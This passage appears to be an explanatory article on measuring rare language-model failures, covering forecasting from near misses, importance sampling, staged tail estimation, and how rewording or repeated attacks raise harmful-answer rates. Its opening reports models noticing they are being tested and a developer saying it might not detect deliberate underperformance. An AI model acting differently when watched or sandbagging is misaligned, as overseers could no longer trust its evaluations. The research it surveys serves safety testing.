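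Test recognition remains a problem in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but talked about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it observed in GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI said it would probably not notice if Astra deliberately underperformed.

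OpenAI could learn less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor's, which makes hidden misconduct harder to find. Whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, OpenAI now monitors it for misaligned behavior, at a "significant compute cost". Monitoring real use covers far more cases than testing before release, but it can only detect misbehavior after it has started.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

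A developer may be able to learn about a rare failure before it happens by looking at near misses. A model that refuses a request once may still have a small chance of complying, and that chance varies from request to request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most failure-prone requests in a small sample to predict the worst request in a much larger one. Their method has four steps:

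1. Collect a sample of perhaps 1,000 requests of the kind expected in use.
2. For each request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer requests.

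The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the extremes follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the line nearly straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way and check the assumption against data.

In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts. With each tenfold increase in the number of requests, −ln p for the worst request falls by a third.

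| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to predict the probability for the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error here, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

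Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled whole answers. In that test, the method predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of its predictions were correct.

A line through ten points depends heavily on which requests were in the sample, and the tail may not be straight yet. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas popular services receive billions of requests. They also drew both samples from the same source, so the results don't cover new uses or attackers who adapt to the model. There might be no warning of a failure with a very specific trigger, because every request without the trigger could look safe.

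### Looking where failures are likely

Another approach is to make failures more common during testing and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, testers draw cases from an altered distribution Q instead of the real one, P, and count each failure as

P(case) / Q(case)

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under Q, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average still matches the true failure rate, and testers see enough failures to estimate it.

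In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create Q by steering a model's internal activity toward unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it on fairly small models that don't write out their reasoning.

Kim and colleagues found that failures on school mathematics problems clustered on a few inputs. In one type of problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By sampling such inputs more often, they measured failure rates with up to 156 times fewer trials. But this method has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them, and they left out cases where failures were too rare to observe.

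Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They first find, say, the most extreme tenth of cases, then search near those for the most extreme tenth of that group, and so on. Five stages reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. However, they generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and caution that the results don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

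### When use changes or someone searches

Each of these figures describes a model on a particular set of requests. Suppose that a phrase always makes a model fail but appears in only one request in ten million. A test of three million ordinary requests has a 74% chance of not including it. If someone then posts the phrase online and it spreads to one request in 1,000, the failure rate from that phrase rises by a factor of 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed and the original bound was correct.

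Even ordinary rewording can change how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to break the safeguards. For one question about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling could never confirm the smaller figure, but the difference is so large that a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

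Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, a program that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each attempt can do better. The worst-case theory described earlier also suggests that a prompt that triggers the behavior may exist even when the average rate is tiny.

Testers can search for prompts that trigger the behavior, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't show how probable it is. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to ever occur in practice and still miss others.

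### Counting errors in cells

Biologists can measure much lower error rates directly, partly because cells provide so many trials. A human cell copies about six billion letters of DNA each time it divides. To find rare mutations in bacteria, a researcher can spread a billion cells on a plate containing an antibiotic that kills all but the resistant ones, then count the colonies that grow.

Sequencing machines have the same problem as automatic graders, since they misread letters far more often than cells miscopy them. One solution is to read several copies of the same molecule and accept a change only if it appears in all of them. This works because reading errors are mostly random, so the same error rarely appears in every copy. Language-model graders tend to share mistakes, so they probably gain less from repetition, though this is an inference.

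Measured error rates in cells also depend on conditions and differ from codon to codon. But there are only 64 codons, so a biologist can test every one, whereas no developer can list all the requests people might send to a model.
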